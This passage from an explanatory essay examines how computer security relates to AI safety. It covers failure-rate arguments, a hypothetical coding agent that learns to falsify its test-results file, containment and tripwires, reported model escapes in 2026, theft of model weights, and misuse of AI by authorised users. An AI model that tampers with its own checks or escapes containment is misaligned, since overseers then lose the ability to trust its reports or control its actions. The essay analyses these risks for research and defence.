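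These results show that networks tolerate many changes that weren't designed to harm them, but they are weaker evidence that networks tolerate carefully chosen changes. Image classifiers, for example, cope much better with random noise than with adversarial examples. Pope also noted that models become more robust as they grow, but in the 2025 competition to attack AI agents, larger models were not consistently harder to break.

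Pope's better argument is that training has no opponent. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But if a training method gives a model good values 99% of the time, the figure should stay at 99%, because nothing in the training process looks for ways to defeat the method. Pope considered such a method very close to a full solution.

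How reassuring this is depends on what happens in the other 1% of cases. If developers used the method for 100 independent training runs, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

That might be acceptable if they could recognise the failed model and delete it. It would be much worse if the model behaved well until its release.

An AI with generally good values can still sometimes behave badly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times. An agent that made a serious mistake in one of every million tasks would make about 50 a day if people gave it 50 million tasks a day. None of these mistakes would require an attacker, so the public could have a serious safety problem even if Pope is right about training.

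Pope accepted that a finished model faces opponents, because users try to trick it, and that a badly misaligned model would itself be an opponent. But he did not think a model had to resist every possible trick. Torture or starvation could make almost any person behave badly, and people with good values try to avoid such situations. He thought developers could more easily train a model to avoid manipulation than make it immune.

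In the comments on Pope's essay, one reader agreed that training does not "think back" at the developer, but added that the resulting AI system might, so the developer has to be suspicious before training, when choosing the examples and score the system will learn from. They disagreed mainly about how many of the likely choices would produce a misaligned system. The reader thought good values were a small target that most choices would miss, while Pope thought researchers had made enormous progress in getting models to generalise as people intended.

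Pope also argued that the security mindset would be a terrible way to give children good values. The same reader replied that parents childproof their homes, for example by locking up the bleach, without thinking of a toddler as an enemy. The reader admitted that childproofing does not teach values, so the example supports adding security to good training but does not rebut Pope's point about the training itself.

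By 2026 some models had found ways around their restrictions without a human attacker. Pope's view that a model does not work against its developers is therefore less certain for agents than it was for the chatbots of 2023. These cases do not settle the argument about values, because OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards before the first incident.

### When one failure is too many

Security teams expect some attacks to succeed. If a bank handles a million payments and one in every 10,000 is fraudulent, it has 100 frauds to refund and can learn from each one. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker wrote that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to "make sure zero attacks succeed". They argued that a superintelligent system might not allow a second attempt.

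The difference in required reliability is enormous. Suppose a system has a million opportunities to cause an irreversible disaster, and its developers want a 99% chance that it never does. If the opportunities are independent, the chance p of disaster at each one must satisfy

(1 − p)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99,

so p can be no more than about one in 100 million. No ordinary series of tests could confirm such a low rate, particularly if a failed test would itself be the disaster.

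Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also believed that every security system eventually fails, so by their account AI safety needs a kind of system that cannot exist, one that never fails. They did not think anyone could enforce a ban on general AI, but suggested that people could get most of the benefits from systems designed for a single domain. If they are right, the most important thing AI developers can learn from security may be which systems to build.

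Shah was more hopeful because he expected AI systems to cause smaller failures before a catastrophic one. Developers could learn from those failures much as security teams learn from breaches. He said his view assumed gradual progress, and that he would be much less optimistic if AI systems suddenly became far more capable.

OpenAI's two containment failures in 2026 give him some support, because neither was a catastrophe and the company improved its security after each. But the first improvements did not prevent the second escape, so a small failure helps only if developers learn enough from it before they build a much stronger system.

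The contrast with security is also weaker than it seems, because some breaches can't be undone. A hospital can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't make stolen patient records secret again. Security engineers already guard against such losses by strictly limiting access and by not collecting information they don't need.

### A model that cheats on its test

AI systems exploited flaws in their goals long before modern language models existed. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention one that learned to pause a game to avoid losing it. A modern example shows the practical difference between treating this problem as one of safety and treating it as one of security.

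Suppose a company trains a coding agent to repair faulty programs. After each attempt, a scoring program runs 40 tests and records the results in a file. The agent's reward is the share of tests passed. The company has mistakenly given the agent permission to edit the results file. The agent's repairs pass 34 tests on average, for a reward of 0.85, but it can get a reward of 1 by changing the file to show 40 passes.

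At first, the agent edits the file in only one of 1,000 attempts. Suppose each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its score. The odds of cheating start at 1 to 999, and every round multiplies them by 1/0.85, or about 1.18. After n rounds the odds are

(1/0.85)ⁿ / 999.

The odds of cheating pass 1 to 1 in round 43, when the agent cheats in more than half of its attempts. Real training is more complicated, but in this example cheating spread without anyone planning it. According to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the "adversary" in such cases may be a "relatively stupid optimization process".

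The company could call this a bug, an attack or a badly set goal.

| Diagnosis | What the engineer would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the test | Remove the agent's permission to edit the file, and discard the false scores | The agent finds another flaw |
| An attack by the agent | Move the scoring to a separate machine, search the logs for other tampering, and ask a red team to look for more flaws | The agent writes programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers |
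| A badly set goal | Reward the agent for passing tests it has never seen and for repairs that experts approve | The agent learns to satisfy the experts without repairing the program |

All three descriptions are partly true. The file permission was a mistake, the agent interfered with a security boundary that its developers thought they had, and the reward favoured a high score over a working program. The engineer can learn which problem is most urgent by correcting the permission and watching what the agent does next. If it goes back to honest repairs, the bug was probably the main problem. If it starts writing programs that work only on the tests, the reward needs to change. If it gets around the new restriction or conceals its edits, the company should treat it as an attacker before giving it any more access.

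Punishing the agent whenever someone catches it cheating is risky by itself, because the agent may learn to cheat where nobody is looking. Using a second AI model to judge the repairs does not necessarily solve the problem, because the judge is also a learned model and may have flaws that the agent can learn to exploit during training.

Correcting the permission also does not undo what the agent has learned. After 43 rounds, it has a strong tendency to edit results files, and it may try the same thing in a customer's system. The company would do better to go back to a copy of the agent from before the cheating spread, correct the test and the reward, and retrain from there.

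## What became of the security heading after 2015?

The Future of Life Institute used the security heading again in a list of research topics in 2017, but most later authors split it up. Some organisations have since brought parts of it back together, though there is little sign that they got the idea from the 2015 agenda. The heading had little direct influence even on the grants that the institute awarded a few months after publishing the agenda.

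### The 2015 grants

In the summer of 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. The grants went to 32 research projects, a policy research centre and four conferences or educational programmes. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises each project, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* adds technical abstracts and a selection of results.

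In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute listed security as one of four example topics in computer science and estimated that computer science would get about half the money. An equal split among those topics, which the institute never promised, would have given security about an eighth of the total, or four or five grants of average size.

The count below includes a project only if its summary or abstract proposed the kind of work in the second column.

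| Part of the security heading | Work that qualified | Grants | Closest other project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI systems | Studying or resisting deliberate manipulation of an AI system | 1 | Fuxin Li, on image classifiers |
| Defending computers with AI | Using AI to find intruders, malicious software or flaws | 0 | Michael Wellman, on financial markets |
| Containing AI systems | Designing or testing ways to confine an AI system | 0 | Adrian Weller, on AI agents that police other agents |

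The one clear case was Benjamin Rubinstein's project on attacks against learned models. Rubinstein wanted to build software to measure how easily an attacker could evade a finished model or poison its training data. It would treat each attack as an optimisation problem. With a spam filter, for example, it would change a message in whichever direction most reduced the filter's spam score, undo any change that the attacker could not make in practice, and repeat. Automatic differentiation would calculate the direction for many different models, so researchers would not have to design a new attack for each one.

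Li's proposal mentioned that invisible changes to a picture could make a neural network much less accurate, but it did not mention an attacker. Li wanted the network to estimate its own chance of error, so that a robot could avoid dangerous movements when the network was unsure. Wellman planned to search for ways that trading programs could exploit financial markets, where the weaknesses would be in the market's design rather than in software. Weller considered setting traps for misbehaving agents, which is close to a tripwire, but did not propose to confine them. Counting these three would bring the total to only four out of 37.

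The count slightly understates the institute's support for containment. Roman Yampolskiy led none of the 37 projects, but the institute's selection of results includes two of his papers. The institute also partly funded his containment work with Babcock and Kramár, presumably through another researcher's grant. That work is the clearest case of direct influence, because it addressed questions that the long survey had raised.

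Attacks on learned models also got some attention at a workshop that grant recipients helped to organise in June 2016. Participants discussed attacks on both training and test data, and the workshop report recommended having a red team try to poison the data.

It is unclear whether reviewers rejected proposals on security or received very few. The institute's preference for work that DARPA would not fund probably explains the lack of cyber defence projects, since DARPA was then running the Cyber Grand Challenge. It does not explain the lack of containment projects, because containment was the kind of speculative, long-term research the institute wanted.

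### The 2017 landscape

Richard Mallah, who had given major input to the agenda, wrote the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) for a conference that January. He borrowed heavily from the agenda, kept its four headings as chapters, with "validity" renamed "validation", and added a chapter on mathematical and philosophical foundations. The security chapter runs about three pages and covers all three parts of the 2015 heading.

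In 2015, AI for defence meant using AI to protect computers in general, but in Mallah's landscape an advanced AI agent would mainly use its abilities to protect itself, by detecting intrusions, analysing malicious software and looking for its own flaws. This fits the security heading better, because the work makes an AI system more robust.

Mallah put automated searches of a program's code under verification, as the best alternative to a proof, but kept red teams under security if they worked without the code. The division was not very clean, because the landscape's main example of a red team was the Cyber Grand Challenge, where systems also had to find and repair flaws in their own programs.

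The chapter adds adversarial examples and poisoned data, which the agenda had left out of its security passages. It also has an entry on protecting an AI system's goals from tampering. It covers containment in only three sentences, far less than the long survey does, and has a separate entry on tripwires.

Mallah described a tripwire as a deliberate, believable weakness with an alarm attached. The hospital in the earlier examples could leave the password for a fake administrator account in an error log. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to use the account, so a login would reveal either an intruder or a maintenance agent that was exceeding its permissions. Mallah said security teams already used such traps against intruders.

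### Accidents and attackers

Open Philanthropy, which helped to fund the 2015 grants, had grouped the risks differently from the start. Its early review covered loss of control of an advanced AI system in one section, and cyberattacks, surveillance and military uses in another. It said that the most active organisations, such as MIRI, had not focused on misuse. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, thought that the military use of advanced AI might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

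Amodei's best-known paper from this period was nevertheless about accidents. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that they strongly supported work on security but would discuss "unintended and harmful behavior" instead. They gave the example of an office cleaning robot that might switch off its camera if its designers reward it for seeing no mess.

Some ideas from containment reappear in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as ways to prevent accidents. Amodei and colleagues suggested tripwires for catching an agent that cheats on its reward, and a sandbox to keep it from tampering with the reward signal. They also considered penalising an agent for gaining influence that it might never use. With this penalty, a robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it didn't plan to spill any.

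"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" found a problem with one measure of this influence, called *empowerment*, the amount of information an agent can send into its surroundings through its actions. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. Counting the bits that leave a container has the same weakness as a measure of danger. Unlike a container, a penalty on influence depends on the agent's training, and it would do little to stop an agent that had learned the wrong goal.

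This paper has links to the 2015 agenda, but none of them involved the security heading. The paper cites the agenda as an earlier call for safety research. Two of its authors received grants in 2015, Paul Christiano for work on keeping AI systems under human control and Jacob Steinhardt for a summer programme for gifted school students. Open Philanthropy also thought it possible, though unlikely, that "Dario", presumably Amodei, had kept some of the grant money from going to harmful projects.

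*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, covered deliberate threats to digital, physical and political security. It considered both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, and recommended red teams and formal verification as defences. It did not cover how to contain an AI system that misbehaves by itself.

Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Steinhardt divided the field again in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They put adversarial examples under robustness, along with rare events that nobody causes on purpose. They put backdoors under monitoring because developers have to detect them inside a trained model. They gave AI for cyber defence a separate heading, which they later called "systemic safety", but did not include a heading for containment.

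They gave a better reason than the 2015 agenda did for including cyber defence. An attacker could use a flaw in ordinary software to take over an AI system running on it, so a tool that repairs the software also protects that system. They added that some models might be unsuitable for wide distribution and would need secure computers.

### Security as a shared name

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech.

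Despite this emphasis on human attackers, the institute still studies how people might lose control of AI. It tests the safeguards that protect models from misuse, measures how well models can attack networks, and funds alignment research. Its work now covers much the same topics as the 2015 heading. The government did not cite the 2015 agenda when it explained the institute's name, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

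In December 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risk, to three areas:

- **Secure:** protecting AI systems, including their models and data
- **Defend:** using AI to improve cyber defence
- **Thwart:** resisting attacks that use AI

NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to follow this preliminary version with a fuller public draft later that year.

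For each outcome in the framework, the draft discusses what an organisation should consider in each area. When planning how to detect attacks, for instance, the hospital might watch its maintenance agent for signs of tampering, use an AI tool to pick out suspicious logins, and prepare for more convincing fraudulent emails written by attackers' models.

All three areas match something in the short-term passage of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, which mentions attacks on AI systems, AI tools for defenders and attackers' use of AI. The match is weak evidence of influence, because people ask similar questions about many new technologies. A police force that buys drones, for example, has to protect them from hackers, decide how to use them, and prepare for criminals who use drones.

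NIST's three headings do not include containment. The hospital could still use the framework's ordinary advice on permissions and network access to restrict an agent that misbehaves by itself. But it would have to recognise this risk unprompted, and standard security advice would not help it determine whether the agent was behaving well only because someone was watching.

The table shows where each document put the three parts of the security heading, and what links it to the 2015 agenda.

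| Document | Protecting AI systems | Defending with AI | Containing AI | Link to the 2015 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 landscape | Security | Security and verification | Security | Direct: same institute, shared text and headings |
| *Concrete Problems* | Left to others | Left to others | A few ideas, under accidents | Cites the agenda; two authors had 2015 grants |
| *Malicious Use* | Included | Included | Left out | Shared concerns, but a different way of sorting them |
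| *Unsolved Problems* | Robustness and monitoring | Systemic safety | No heading | One author had a 2015 grant |
| NIST draft | Secure | Defend | No heading | Resemblance only |

### Theft of model weights

The agenda's security passages do not discuss stolen models. Its definition of security covers only "manipulation", and stealing a copy of a model leaves the original unchanged. The long survey's question about preventing unauthorized access fits model theft better.

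This gap was less obvious in 2015, when researchers often published their models and could train many of them fairly cheaply. Ten years later, a leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and most of that investment was in its weights. A thief with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot revoke the stolen copy as it could a stolen password.

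In May 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and defined five security levels according to the strongest attack a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
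| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on a high-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels give the threat model that the agenda left out, at least for theft. Defences that stop a criminal group may fail against a state, so calling a system "secure" means little without naming the attacker. Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic repeated this judgment in February 2026, when it revised its safety policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

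Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. These required two people to authorise access to the model's weights and limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels to recommend protections for models with dangerous abilities. Outsiders usually have to rely on what the companies say about their own security, because publishing the details would also help thieves.

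The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are large. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes, so the file contains 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 million bits a second, copying takes about 18 days, which gives a security team much longer to notice.

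The same limit would slow an AI system that tried to copy itself to another computer, since it would have to send the same file. Protection against theft is therefore one of the strongest practical links between outside security and containment, though the agenda did not mention it.

A competitor without a model's weights may still be able to copy some of its abilities through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account, which might not look suspicious from one customer. Limits on copying the weights cannot prevent distillation, because the company sells access to the answers.

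### Misuse by authorized users

The definition was also restricted to "unauthorized parties", which left out people who misuse a system they are allowed to operate. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* covered one such danger, the possibility that autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists, but placed it under law and ethics.

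In 2017, Mallah added "misuse risk" to the security chapter. A highly capable agent might do exactly what its operators asked, even if they asked for something harmful. Mallah called technical defences against this "very underexplored" and suggested requiring approval from a large number of operators. A hospital could use a small version of this rule to stop a single administrator from having the maintenance agent copy a celebrity's medical records. The rule would fail if the approvers colluded.

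Requiring several operators is less practical for a public chatbot, whose millions of users each give it instructions alone. Developers instead train models to refuse harmful requests, and they also monitor for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. These measures can fail when a user lies about the purpose of a request. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers could use the agent without breaking into Anthropic's computers, and they told it that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences.

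Containment also conflicts with preventing misuse, because builders of a container usually trust the operators and give them ways to inspect the AI system, change it and switch it off. A dishonest operator could use the same powers to remove the system's safeguards or order it to attack somebody. Shared approval and tamper-proof logs would help too, but an emergency shutdown should not have to wait for a second person's approval.
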